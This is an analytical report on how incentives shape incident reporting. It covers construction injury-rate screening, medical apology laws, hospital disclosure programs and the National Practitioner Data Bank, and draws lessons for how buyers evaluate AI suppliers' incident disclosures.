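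The researchers also surveyed 1,390 employees about safety climate, meaning how seriously workers think their employer takes safety. Contractors with a poor climate left out 81% of eligible injuries, compared with 47% for those with a good one. At those rates, a contractor with a poor climate could have nearly three times as many injuries as one with a good climate and still show the same TRIR. Screening on the logs would therefore have misled clients most about contractors with a poor climate, which needed the closest watching.

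*Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* covers only one site, and it doesn't show that screening caused the omissions, because it has no comparison group of contractors whose clients ignored injury rates.

Firms can also keep injuries out of the rate by classifying them as minor. *Injury surveillance in construction* (2003) describes another large project, where 481 workers went to an urban emergency department. The site classified an estimated 128 of those cases as recordable. Some of the others were correctly left off the log, since a visit that ends with a clear X-ray and no treatment isn't recordable, but it seems unlikely that all of them were.

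Confusion about the rules accounts for some of the errors. Wuellner, Bonauto and colleagues (2014), in *SOII Undercount Research*, surveyed 701 workplaces in Washington State and estimated that only 28% of those keeping logs followed OSHA's criteria when deciding what to record. Many logged whatever their workers' compensation insurance had accepted as a claim. Some recorded too much. Only 17% of workplaces would have correctly left out a worker whose X-ray showed no broken bone. Employers had been working under the same OSHA rules for about a decade by then. AI suppliers don't yet have a settled definition of an incident, so buyers should expect at least as many honest mistakes.

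### Pressure on workers, doctors and employers

GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) includes a national survey of doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. More than a third said company officials or workers had asked them for treatment that was inadequate but would keep an injury off the employer's log. Fifty-three percent had felt pressure from company officials to play down injuries, and 47% had felt it from workers. One practitioner described a manager who took an injured worker from provider to provider until one certified that first aid was enough.

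Workers had their own reasons not to report injuries. Two-thirds of the practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Half knew of incentive programs at the workplaces they served that rewarded workers when few injuries were recorded. Under such a program, a worker who reports an injury may cause colleagues to lose the reward too. More than three-quarters of practitioners believed that workers sometimes avoided reporting for this reason, although 72% said the programs motivated people to work safely.

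Among practitioners who had felt pressure from workers, 61% knew of an incentive program, compared with 41% of those who had not. The programs may cause the pressure, but dangerous workplaces may also be more likely to adopt them. In a later report, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO found little research on how the programs affect reporting.

A low injury rate can also hide a much larger danger. A refinery in Texas City, Texas, tied employees' bonuses to low injury rates before an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180, according to Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012).

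Federal audits added very little to the chance that an employer would be caught under-recording injuries. OSHA checked the records of about 250 high-hazard worksites a year out of roughly 130,000, or about one in 520. GAO found that inspectors interviewed workers in only about half of these audits, and usually interviewed fewer than the procedures recommended. Inspectors also arrived about two years after the injuries, when many workers had left or forgotten the details. An injured worker could still expose under-recording by complaining.

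### Does bidding cause under-recording?

People GAO interviewed said employers might underreport injuries because a high injury rate makes it harder to win contracts, and GAO named construction as an industry where this happens. But GAO did not measure the effect.

Wuellner and Bonauto (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Employer Recordkeeping and Underreporting in the BLS Survey*, interviewed record keepers at 110 Washington workplaces and compared each workplace's answers to a federal injury survey with its workers' compensation claims. Forty-two workplaces had left at least one eligible claim out of the survey.

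| Use of injury data | Workplaces that reported every claim | Workplaces that left out a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Included in bids for contracts | 24% | 19% |
| Used to judge the job performance of supervisors or record keepers | 13% | 33% |

Workplaces that put injury data in their bids were no more likely to under-report injuries than those that did not. The difference in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, and it is in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction.

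This is the only direct test of the bidding theory among these studies, but it is weak. Only 24 workplaces included injury data in bids, construction firms were among the least willing to take part, and the comparison excludes injuries for which the worker never filed a claim. The test could easily have failed to detect a real effect of bidding.

The second row is more informative because that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Record keepers seem to leave out more injuries when the count affects their own or their supervisors' evaluations. If an AI supplier loses a contract over its incident count and then cuts the bonuses of the engineers who log incidents, those engineers could start leaving out more incidents too. A buyer could ask how the supplier evaluates them.

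A larger study gives the bidding theory some indirect support. Wuellner, Adams and Bonauto (2016), in *Unreported Workers’ Compensation Claims to the BLS Survey*, matched nine years of Washington claims with the federal survey and found that employers had reported about 70% of the claims to the survey. Claims at construction firms with 250 or more employees were about twice as likely to go unreported as claims at manufacturers of that size. But claims at small education employers were even more likely to go unreported, though these employers seem unlikely to compete on injury rates. The researchers concluded that the reasons probably differ between industries.

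They found no such excess among construction firms with fewer than 50 employees, even though a single injury raises a small firm's rate the most. *Injury underreporting among small establishments in the construction industry* (2011) found instead that small construction firms were the most likely to under-report. The results may differ because workers at small firms file fewer claims, which makes their employers' logs look more complete than they are when compared with claims.

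### Why the rate is mostly chance for small firms

A client can misjudge a contractor even if the contractor records every injury honestly. Suppose the roofing firm's long-run rate is 2.0, below the cut-off of 3.0. With only 20 workers, it would average 0.4 injuries a year. If injuries occur at random, it has a 33% chance of at least one in a given year, and one is enough to fail the screening. A firm of the same size with a long-run rate of 6.0, twice the cut-off, would have no injuries in about 30% of years and would pass.

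If the client averaged injury rates over three years, the dangerous firm's chance of passing would fall to about 13%. The safe firm would still fail about a third of the time, because two injuries in three years would put it over the limit.

Hallowell and colleagues calculated how uncertain the rate is for firms of different sizes. All three firms below have a measured rate of 2.0, and the last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the true rate.

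| Hours worked | Full-time workers for a year | Injuries | Likely true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.4 to 11.3 |
| 1 million | 500 | 10 | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| 10 million | 5,000 | 100 | 1.6 to 2.4 |

They also analyzed 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies and concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation in the injury rate was random. A company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no link between the rate and deaths.

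The paper's total of 3.26 trillion hours worked looks wrong, because the ten companies would have needed more than 100 million full-time workers between them for 15 years to reach it. The ranges in the table don't depend on that total, so the small-numbers problem remains. The finding on deaths is less secure, because deaths are so rare that a modest link could easily go undetected in ten companies' records.

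"Mostly random" also overstates the case against comparing large contractors by their injury rates. The 96% to 98% figure describes how badly the model predicted a company's results from its own history, but a client compares different companies, which may differ a lot. By Hallowell and colleagues' calculations, two firms that each worked 5 million hours are clearly distinguishable if one has an injury rate of 0.5 and the other has a rate of 2.0.

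AI buyers will face the small-numbers problem whenever serious incidents are rare. A supplier that honestly reports none in 100,000 tasks could still have a true rate of about 30 per million. AI systems can build up exposure much faster than roofers, so a buyer might get a stable rate for common errors within months. But the calculation assumes that incidents are independent. One faulty update can stop fifty payments in a day, and the buyer learns about only one fault from those fifty incidents. A supplier may also replace its model several times a year, so a 100-month record would mostly cover systems it no longer sells.

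### The case for screening anyway

The injury rate has practical advantages for a client choosing a contractor. Employers must keep the logs anyway, the definition is the same across industries, and OSHA can fine firms that falsify them. Since 2016 most employers that keep logs have also had to upload their annual totals to OSHA, which publishes them, according to *Does OSHA’s Injury Tracking Application Data Provide Reliable Representation of U.S. Company Injury and Illness Metrics?* A client can therefore check a contractor's numbers against the ones OSHA published, though both sets come from the contractor.

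Screening may also have made construction safer, since it gave contractors that wanted to keep their clients good reason to buy guardrails and train their crews. Welch, Dong and colleagues report that the rate of injuries causing lost work time fell by as much as 92% at the largest construction employers between 1988 and 1999.

But Welch and colleagues doubted that all of the decline was real. Injuries that led to restricted duties rose from 0.7 to 1.2 per 100 workers between 1990 and 2000, which suggests that employers were bringing injured workers back on lighter work instead of recording days off. At least 14% of construction employers in Massachusetts also misclassified employees as independent contractors, whose injuries they didn't have to record. An AI supplier could similarly attribute an incident to the company that built the underlying model.

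No published study appears to separate the effect of client screening from the effects of other changes in construction over those years, so the fall in recorded injuries is weak evidence that screening worked.

### What clients can measure instead

Hallowell and colleagues recommend that clients stop using the injury rate as their main test of contractors and instead measure precautions directly and often. Their backers included contractors, who might welcome an end to screening by injury rate, but also utilities and oil companies that hire contractors.

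*Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) describes one such measure, the high-energy control assessment. An observer visits a site, lists the hazards with enough energy to kill someone, such as a suspended load, and records what share have an effective control. A single visit can yield many observations even if nobody has been hurt for years, which reduces the small-numbers problem. In *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the safety professionals' society ASSP, Erkal recommends combining several measures in a balanced scorecard.

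Another proposal, listed in CSRA's *Alternatives to TRIR*, is to weight injuries by severity. A client would then no longer count a cut that needs stitches the same as a death, but the score would still rely on the contractor's injury log. Weighting could also make small firms' scores even less stable, because one rare, severe injury would dominate the result.

It is unclear how many clients have switched to alternative measures. INGAA (2024), a US pipeline industry association, has published a guide to implementing one, but that doesn't show that pipeline companies use the measure to choose contractors.

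Employers have been slow to make the same change in their incentive programs. Some "behavior-based" programs reward workers for reporting near misses or suggesting improvements. A 2010 GAO survey, summarized in ECRI's *GAO Report* (2012), found such programs at 14% of US manufacturers, while 22% rewarded low injury rates. In Washington State, Wuellner, Bonauto and colleagues estimated that 29% of workplaces with safety incentives counted injuries, while only 3% measured whether workers identified or fixed hazards.

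A contractor that measures its own precautions still has an incentive to mislead. It can assess hazards at its tidiest sites or overlook a missing control. Random inspections like Acea's would prevent much of this, but the client has to pay for them.

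## Apology laws for doctors

A client that wanted contractors to record every injury could promise not to hold the log against them. Most US states have made doctors a similar promise. If a doctor apologizes after something goes wrong and the patient later sues for malpractice, an apology law keeps the apology out of the trial. Massachusetts passed the first such law in 1986. Lesaca (2026), in *Medical apology laws don’t reduce malpractice lawsuits*, puts the current count at 39 states, the District of Columbia and Guam.

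Defense lawyers and insurers had long told doctors to admit nothing. Apology laws might have made doctors more candid, but Fields, Mello and Kachalia point out in *Apology laws and malpractice liability* (2020) that legislators mainly wanted fewer lawsuits, because they believed patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue. Researchers have therefore measured lawsuits and payments, and much less is known about whether doctors became more honest.

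### What the laws keep out of court

Most apology laws protect only expressions of sympathy, while a minority also protect admissions of fault. The two example apologies below come from Fields, Mello and Kachalia.

| Evidence | No apology law | Law protecting sympathy only | Law also protecting fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry this happened" | Jury can hear it | Excluded | Excluded |
| "I'm sorry I hurt you by giving you the wrong medication" | Jury can hear it | Jury can hear the admission | Excluded |
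| The patient's medication chart | Jury can see it | Jury can see it | Jury can see it |

Even the broadest apology law keeps only the doctor's statement out of evidence. A patient given the wrong drug can still sue and use the chart to prove the mistake.

It isn't always clear which kind of law a state has. *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* (2021) counts nine states that protect admissions of fault, but other researchers count five. Arizona's law is clear because it names statements of "responsibility" and "liability". Ohio's law protects an "apology", which courts had read as sympathy only. Then, in a lawsuit against a psychiatrist over a patient's suicide, the court decided that the word also covers an admission of fault. North Dakota's law also uses the word "apology", but the 2021 review classes it as sympathy-only. A cautious doctor there would probably not rely on it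 when admitting a mistake.

### Why an apology can prevent a lawsuit or cause one

Ho and Liu (2011), in *Does Sorry Work?*, model a patient who already knows about the error and cares about the doctor's intentions as well as money. In their model, an apology affects the chance that the patient sues in three ways:

change in the chance of suing = apology's value as evidence + effect of an easier settlement − reluctance to sue someone who apologized

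The middle term is positive because an apology makes a settlement more likely, which lowers the court costs a patient risks by starting a claim. An apology law sets the first term to zero, so doctors have less to lose by apologizing and should do it more often. Lawsuits should become rarer if patients' reluctance to sue outweighs the attraction of an easy settlement.

Ho and Liu acknowledge that apologies could increase lawsuits when they reveal errors patients didn't know about. Suppose a family doctor overlooks a symptom for two years, and the patient puts the worsening illness down to bad luck until the doctor apologizes. Even if the law keeps the apology from the jury, the patient now knows about the error and can request the records and pay an expert to read them.

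McMichael (2019), in *The Failure of “Sorry”*, adds the possibility that the laws do nothing, because doctors apologize no more often than before.

### The insurer's records

*Sorry Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested these ideas with records from a large malpractice insurer. The records covered 90% of US doctors in one specialty, about 9,000 people, over eight years ending in 2011. The researchers kept the specialty confidential, but it includes both surgeons and doctors who don't operate. Unlike public data, the records included claims that ended without payment, which are more than half of all claims.

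Many states adopted apology laws during those years. The 2016 draft of *Sorry Is Never Enough* counts 20 new sympathy-only laws between 2004 and 2011. The researchers could therefore compare claims in states with and without a law as the laws spread. The published analysis covers only sympathy-only laws, because too few states protected admissions of fault. A summary on Newswise gives the size of the effects:

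| Effect of an apology law | Surgeons | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | No change | No change |
| Chance that a claim becomes a lawsuit | No change | 46% higher |
| Payments to patients | Little difference | More than doubled |

If 50 of every 100 claims against non-surgeons would have become lawsuits without an apology law, about 73 would have become lawsuits with one. The laws also raised the cost of defending doctors, according to Holland & Hart's *Doctors, Don’t Expect a Partial ‘Sorry’ to Reduce Liability*.

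McMichael and his coauthors think the two groups differ because of what patients already know. A patient with a surgical sponge left inside the body doesn't need an apology to suspect a mistake. An apology reveals far more when a doctor missed a symptom, because the patient may never have suspected a mistake otherwise. It can also embolden a patient who was unsure.

This explanation is plausible, but the results fit only part of it well. The total number of claims against non-surgeons stayed about the same, when it should have risen if apologies had alerted many patients to errors they would otherwise have missed. More of the claims became lawsuits, which looks more like patients who already had a complaint becoming confident enough to sue. The laws could also have alerted some patients and soothed about as many others, but the totals can't show whether that happened.

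Poor apologies are another possible cause. A doctor who can safely say "I'm sorry this happened" but not explain why may sound evasive and make the patient angrier. If so, the problem would be that the protection is too narrow, and a law that also covered explanations might work better. The insurer study can't test this, because it left out the states with broader laws.

McMichael also looked for signs that apology laws made doctors less afraid of lawsuits. Doctors may order extra care to protect themselves from being sued, so a law that reduced this fear should have reduced such care. In *The Failure of “Sorry”*, he examined 1.6 million hospital stays for heart attacks between 1999 and 2011. He found no change in the types of treatment, and patients stayed in the hospital longer after a state adopted an apology law. He also found some evidence of higher mortality, but an apology law seems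 unlikely to cause heart attack deaths, so this result may reflect other differences between the states.

### Earlier evidence that the laws worked

Ho and Liu reached a more favorable conclusion eight years before *Sorry Is Never Enough*. They used federal data on 225,319 malpractice payments for incidents between 1991 and 2007 to compare states before and after they adopted an apology law with states that had none. They controlled for other malpractice reforms and found no sign that the trends had diverged before the laws passed.

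For the most severe injuries, a case was 19% to 20% more likely to settle in any given year under an apology law, and the average payment was $55,000 to $73,000 lower. For insignificant injuries, the number of paid claims fell by roughly 16% to 18%. Ho and Liu's companion paper, *What's an Apology Worth?*, estimated that the laws cut the average payment across all cases by $32,342, or 12.8%, with the largest savings in fields such as obstetrics and anesthesia.

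Ho and Liu first found, however, that the number of paid claims increased by 14% to 15%. They argue that cases were settling sooner, so more of them had reached the database by the time of the study. To check, they compared four states that had adopted laws before 2002 with states that never had. The increase was concentrated in recent incidents and disappeared for older ones, which had had time to settle anyway. This supports their explanation, though four states is a small sample. They also found almost no effect on doctors' malpractice premiums, possibly because regulators limit how quickly premiums can change.

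### Why the two sets of results differ

The federal database leaves out claims that ended without a payment. If an apology law led a hundred more patients to sue and all of them lost, Ho and Liu's figures would not change, but the insurer would record a hundred more lawsuits and the cost of defending them. The insurer's records are therefore better for measuring the total burden of lawsuits.

The database also omits payments made by hospitals instead of individual practitioners, so a law that encouraged hospitals to settle on their doctors' behalf could appear to reduce payments. Ho and Liu cite a comparison with other records, which found that the database missed about 20% of cases but that this share did not jump in California after the state passed its law. The omission is therefore less likely to explain their results.

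Ho and Liu's data cover every kind of medical practice, while the insurer's cover one unnamed specialty. Both results could be correct if apologies calm patients in fields where injuries are obvious but alert them to errors in fields where errors are hard to see. Obstetrics, where Ho and Liu found large savings, may be a field where injuries are obvious. But they also found large savings in cases where a doctor had failed to diagnose an illness, and patients often have trouble noticing those errors. That counts somewhat against the idea that apologies alert patients, but doesn't refute it, because apologies could have prompted many small new claims that lowered the average payment.

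The type of law could matter too. Ho and Liu combined both types after a statistical test found no difference between them, but so few states protected admissions of fault that the test could easily have missed a difference.

The insurer study deserves more weight on whether the laws reduce lawsuits because its data included all the claims, but its findings for non-surgeons may not apply to other specialties. The data also end before most patients could easily read their own electronic records, so patients probably learn less from an apology today than they did in 2011.

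*On the Influence of Apologies on the Likelihood of Lawsuits* (Arbel-Groissman, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) tested apologies themselves instead of the laws. It used ten accounts of disappointing medical care from Reddit, adding one sentence in which the doctor expressed remorse, accepted responsibility or offered to put things right. A comparison group read the same accounts without an apology. In one of the experiments, 395 people rated how likely they would be to sue. Physical and emotional harm strongly affected their answers, but none of the apologies had a statistically significant effect.

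One written sentence is a weak substitute for a conversation with a doctor, and saying you would sue is easier than suing. The participants had also just read about the poor care, so an apology could not alert them to it. The experiment is evidence against the idea that an apology by itself calms people, but it provides little evidence about whether apologies reveal hidden errors.

### Nobody counted the apologies

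Neither research team knew which doctors had apologized. Ho and Liu assumed that the laws led to more apologies, but *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice* wrongly reports this as something they observed. Sorry Works, a group that campaigns for disclosure, criticizes the insurer study because its researchers did not know which doctors had apologized. It also suggests that news stories about medical errors or the activities of trial lawyers could have caused the extra lawsuits. This suggestion is less convincing, because a national wave of news stories would have affected states without apology laws too.

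Without a count of apologies, it is unclear why lawsuits rose. Doctors may have disclosed many more errors, or they may have disclosed the same number in vaguer terms. Lawsuits may also have risen for reasons unrelated to apologies. Lower payments don't show that doctors became more candid either, because a patient who can't use an apology as evidence may have to accept a smaller settlement.

The available figures suggest that disclosure was uncommon, but they don't show whether apology laws changed it. *Improving disclosure of medical error through educational program* reports, based on earlier research, that doctors disclose roughly 30% of errors. In a 2007 survey described by *The Role of Apology Laws in Medical Malpractice*, 95% of 338 US doctors felt obliged to tell patients about harmful errors, but only 41% had ever disclosed a minor error and 5% a major one. The 5% isn't a disclosure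 rate, because some of the other doctors may never have made a major error.

Ho and Liu cite a 2003 survey of hospital risk managers in which 92% said their hospitals would explain a mistake to the patient and 68% said they would include an apology, but only 33% said they would accept responsibility. Repeating the survey in states with and without apology laws would have been a simple way to test whether the laws worked.

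In *Korean physicians' perceptions regarding disclosure of patient safety incidents*, a survey of 910 South Korean physicians, 79.3% agreed that an apology law would lead doctors to disclose more. This is only a prediction, made by people the law would protect. Almost 95% thought doctors should disclose serious errors, but just 39.8% thought they should disclose near misses. Fear of lawsuits can't easily explain that gap, because a patient who suffered no harm has little to sue over. Many doctors may see no reason to mention a near miss.

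According to the 2016 draft, the insurer's records included incidents that doctors had chosen to report before any patient made a claim. The researchers ignored these reports because they were voluntary. For someone studying honest reporting, that would make them the most interesting part of the data, although they went to the insurer and not to patients. No published study appears to have compared how often doctors disclosed errors before and after a state adopted an apology law.

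### An evaluator can't forget a report

Suppose the city in the earlier example tells its evaluators to disregard every incident that a supplier discloses. Supplier A reports that its system sometimes skips a check before stopping a payment. The evaluators deduct nothing for the report itself, but they now know to test that check during the product demonstration or ask A's other customers about it, and they can deduct points for what they find. Similarly, a patient may use an apology as a reason to request the medical records.

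The rule can still help. Suppose dropping the formal deduction cut the cost of reporting an incident from $500,000 to $300,000, and a supplier would lose the same $3 million if caught concealing it. The supplier would then report when the chance of discovery was above one in ten, instead of one in six.

Such a rule protects suppliers least when the recipient learns the most from a report. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in to its systems, so it learned little about the intrusion itself from OpenAI's announcement. Australia learned of the Medicare portal incident from OpenAI, and a promise to disregard OpenAI's email would not have stopped officials from investigating. A buyer that can read the system's logs or run its own tests also learns less from each report, so its suppliers reveal less by reporting honestly.

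Any protection should cover the supplier's explanation of what failed and why, as well as the notice that something went wrong, because the city needs both. If the city shielded only the notice, suppliers would have reason to send ones as vague as "I'm sorry this happened".

A court can keep an apology from the jury even though the patient heard it, but in a small procurement office, the person who receives incident reports may also score the bids. A city could give the two jobs to different people and keep the reports from the evaluators, which would protect suppliers better than telling the evaluators to disregard the reports. But the evaluators might then choose a system that their colleagues knew was cutting off eligible families.

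A malpractice lawsuit is a good result for a patient who learned of a real injury from an apology and won compensation for it, even though researchers and legislators have mostly treated extra lawsuits as a failure of apology laws. A buyer that learns of a dangerous fault from an honest report should also be free to act on it.

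## Hospital disclosure programs and the national record of malpractice payments

Apology laws changed what a jury could hear but didn't require hospitals to handle errors differently. Some hospitals set up disclosure programs, under which they tell patients about errors, investigate them and offer compensation where care was at fault. At two of the best-known programs, in Michigan and Illinois, staff reported many more incidents after the program began. But a federal database also keeps a lasting record of malpractice payments made on behalf of US doctors. Hospitals must check it before they let a doctor practice there, which makes it the closest thing in medicine to a supplier score. Doctors and hospitals have found several ways to avoid being listed in it.

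### What Michigan does after an error

Until 2001, the University of Michigan Health System usually gave a patient's claim to a defense lawyer, and a committee later advised whether to settle or go to trial. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) describes the process that replaced this one.

Suppose a nurse realizes a patient has received the wrong drug. The nurse reports it to the hospital's risk management office, which also takes reports from patients, families and their lawyers. A risk manager with clinical experience gathers the facts and arranges a review of the quality of care, while also responding to the family's concerns. If the investigation finds an error, the hospital admits it and offers compensation. If it finds none, the hospital explains why and fights any claim vigorously. The findings also go to the people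 who review doctors' work and try to prevent the next error.

The University of Illinois adopted a similar program, the Seven Pillars, at its Chicago medical center in 2006. The National Academy of Medicine describes a case in which the hospital suspected that an error during surgery had killed a patient. The hospital investigated, confirmed the error to her family, apologized, paid a settlement for her young children and changed its anesthesia procedures.

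### Fewer lawsuits, and fewer payments

Kachalia and colleagues compared 1,131 claims from before and after Michigan's program began in July 2001.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 hospital stays and outpatient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |
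| Claims paid per year | 53.2 | 31.7 |

Liability costs fell by 59% relative to the hospital's revenue. Candor clearly didn't bring the flood of lawsuits that many hospital lawyers had feared.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so it is less clear that candor caused the improvement. Michigan had restricted malpractice suits in 1994, and claims fell across the state between 2000 and 2007. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, began requiring hospitals to tell patients about unexpected outcomes in 2001, according to *The power and pain of words* (2025). In the program's favor, the hospital's claim rate had been flat for six years and started falling only after the program began. Its total costs were about 39% lower than its actuaries had predicted, though a prediction based on earlier years could easily have missed a statewide decline.

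The fall in Michigan's paid claims is harder to interpret, because a hospital that started telling all patients harmed by medical errors, and paying those it had failed, might expect to pay many more people. Only 2% to 3% of such patients ever ask for money, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledge that the fall may raise concerns about whether the hospital disclosed every error. They also offer more favorable explanations, such as safer care, patients who were satisfied with an honest apology, and the hospital's refusal to pay weak claims. The study can't show which explanation is right, because the hospital's records didn't show which claims began with a disclosure and which ones patients made on their own.

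### Did staff report more incidents?

Michigan also counted the incidents that people reported to risk management, including near misses and general concerns. The count rose almost sixfold, although Kachalia and colleagues point out that linking these reports to open disclosure could in theory have discouraged staff from making them.

| Fiscal year | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 360 |
| 2000 | 2,622 |
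| 2001 (last before the program) | 2,660 |
| 2004 | 4,705 |
| 2005 | 9,420 |
| 2008 | 15,650 |

The hospital can't have treated six times as many patients, so people were probably reporting a larger share of what went wrong. But the program may not have caused most of the increase. Reports had already risen sevenfold in the two years before fiscal 2001, and they doubled in a single year long after the program had started. A jump like that looks more like the effect of new reporting software or a training drive than of slowly growing trust. The safest conclusion is that telling patients about errors didn't stop staff from reporting them.

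The Illinois results point the same way. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, commissioned an outside evaluation of seven projects on patient safety and malpractice, including the one in Illinois. In Chicago, incident reports rose 52%, while claims fell about 42% and lawsuits 47%. Other estimates of the rise in reports go as high as almost double. The evaluators considered the design relatively strong because it tracked each measure for five years before the program and seven years after, which makes it easier to tell a sudden change from an existing trend. It had no comparison hospital either.

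Five hospitals run by Ascension Health, a Catholic hospital chain, trained maternity staff in disclosure and adopted a standard way of handling difficult births. Reported adverse events rose from 43 to 84 per 1,000 births. It seems unlikely that care had become twice as dangerous, since injuries from one common delivery emergency fell by half over the project, but a buyer who saw only the reports would have concluded that it had.

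None of these projects appears to have checked staff reports against an independent count of errors, such as a review of randomly chosen patient files, so they can't show what share of errors staff reported before or after.

### What comparison hospitals add

Two Massachusetts hospital systems adopted a program called CARe (Communication, Apology and Resolution). Mello, Kachalia and colleagues (2017), in *Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism*, found that only 5% of the events in the program led to claims or lawsuits. According to *In patient injury cases, revealing facts, offering apology* (Duff-Brown, 2017), the program covered 989 events from 2013 to 2015, most of them serious enough to cause permanent harm, a longer hospital stay, an invasive procedure or at least three outpatient visits. In 60 of the 989 events, the patient was already planning to sue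 when the program took up the case. Those cases could account for many of the roughly 50 claims, so the 5% may overstate how often disclosure leads to a claim.

Only 9% of the events met the hospitals' conditions for compensation, which required that substandard care had caused serious harm. In about three-quarters of the events, the investigators decided that the care had been acceptable. About a third of the injuries were not caused by the care. A score based on the number of disclosed events would therefore have counted mostly events in which the hospital had done nothing wrong. The same could happen to an AI supplier that reports every wrongly stopped payment before anyone knows whether its software or the city's data caused the error.

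The hospitals were judging their own care, so they had a financial reason to find it acceptable. But the proportion matches earlier research on medical injuries, so there is no sign that they were unusually lenient with themselves. The hospitals' median payment was $75,000, compared with about $225,000 for patients nationally who won malpractice suits. Those patients were probably more seriously injured on average, so the gap doesn't show that the program underpaid people.

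*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) then compared four of the Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones that had no program. The results were much less dramatic than Michigan's. Trends in new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the hospitals, other outcomes showed no significant change, and nothing got worse at any of them. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* reported that new claims fell at the community hospitals and at one of the two teaching hospitals but stayed flat at the comparison hospitals.

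Even this finding is in dispute. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz reported three serious flaws in the statistics in *Reassessing the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims* (2023). Four of the original researchers answered each point in *Reply to LeCraw, Montanera, and Mroz on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Yitshak-Sade, Kachalia and colleagues, 2023) and argued that their critics' preferred method produced inaccurate results. LeCraw, Montanera and Mroz replied in *A Rejoinder on the Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program* (2023) that the study had ignored jumps in outcomes immediately after a program began. They also noted that the original researchers now said they had never meant to show cause and effect. Outsiders can't settle the dispute by rerunning the analysis, because they don't have access to the data under the agreement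 that covers it.

The large drops in Michigan and Illinois come from studies without comparison hospitals. The Massachusetts study, which had comparison hospitals, found smaller and less consistent gains, so some of the large drops probably had other causes. A hospital can probably still admit errors and pay for them without paying more overall, since none of the evaluations in the three states found that costs rose. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier model that predicted disclosure might increase liability costs, but what these hospitals actually paid is better evidence than a forecast. The Massachusetts study measured claims and costs but not staff reports, so the evidence that these programs encourage reporting comes entirely from comparing hospitals with their own past.

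### Hospitals that explained but didn't pay

Disclosure programs have worked best where one organization employs the doctors, insures them and pays the claims. The evaluation for AHRQ notes that the hospital and its doctors there have the same interest in settling. At many community hospitals, the doctors have separate insurers that may want to contest claims. The Illinois team trained ten community hospitals to run its program, but some sent only a few months of claims data, so nobody knows whether the program worked there. AI supply chains often resemble the community hospitals more closely, because the firm that sells a benefits system may have built it on another company's model, and each company has its own lawyers.

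Five New York hospitals adopted the easier half of the program, which was talking to patients about what went wrong. In their first 125 events, according to AHRQ's fuller account of the evaluation, staff explained the cause of the harm in 88% of cases and expressed sympathy in 64%, but took responsibility in only 13%. The hospitals judged that 30 events involved harm from substandard care, but considered compensation appropriate in only nine of them. Staff worried that talking about money would encourage claims and that New York law didn't protect apologies in court. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Support for Disclosure and Apology* (2017) adds that insurers and doctors resisted making offers. It also describes a program that six hospitals and clinics in Washington State tried to run with a liability insurer. They resolved some individual cases, but the full program didn't work because of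 distrust and because some doctors refused to take part.

More recent work suggests that these difficulties persist. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write that 25 years of experience have shown how hard it is to make honesty after harm a reliable practice. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue that the programs' investigations are better than traditional ones at exposing unsafe systems and badly behaved staff, and that hospital leaders must be ready to act on the findings.

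A working group from healthcare organizations with disclosure programs has also called for standard measures of how well such programs perform, and suggested steps toward developing them. According to *Measuring how healthcare organizations respond after patients experience harm* (2025), one obstacle is that clinicians and hospitals worry the measurements could damage their reputations or create legal risk. Scoring organizations on candor can therefore also make people cautious about what they record.

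### A record that follows the doctor

Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank in a 1986 law, and it opened in September 1990. Waters and Budetti (2004), in *The National Practitioner Data Bank*, explain that it records disciplinary actions against doctors and malpractice payments made on their behalf. A hospital must check it when a doctor applies for privileges, meaning permission to treat patients there, and every two years after that.

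Without a shared national record, a surgeon who had lost privileges for dangerous work could move to another state and apply to a hospital that knew nothing about it. Private settlements make such a history even harder to discover. The AHRQ evaluation found that 89% of 124 malpractice settlements at University of Texas hospitals included nondisclosure agreements.

The data bank doesn't calculate a score. Each hospital decides how much an entry matters, as an evaluator would when reading supplier A's list of fourteen incidents. According to *Settle a medical malpractice claim outside of court?* in Becker's Hospital Review, a payment goes on the record even if the doctor did nothing wrong. A doctor can therefore get an entry because an insurer paid $20,000 to settle a weak claim, or avoid one by defeating a strong claim in court.

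Errors in the record can add to the damage. GAO's *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000) found that miscoded reports could mislead hospitals about how severe a disciplinary action had been, and that duplicate reports made some doctors' records look longer than they were. The process for disputing an entry didn't reliably remove mistakes.

### Do doctors refuse to settle?

A doctor who thinks only about the data bank record has a good reason to go to court. A settlement always adds an entry. A trial adds one only about a quarter of the time, since doctors win roughly three-quarters of malpractice jury trials, according to the Jotwell review. The insurer usually pays either way. That win rate exaggerates the advantage of a trial, because doctors with weak defenses tend to settle and would win less often than those who now go to court. A trial also takes years and can be miserable. But a supplier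 deciding whether to report an incident faces the same kind of choice, between a certain loss and a possible one.

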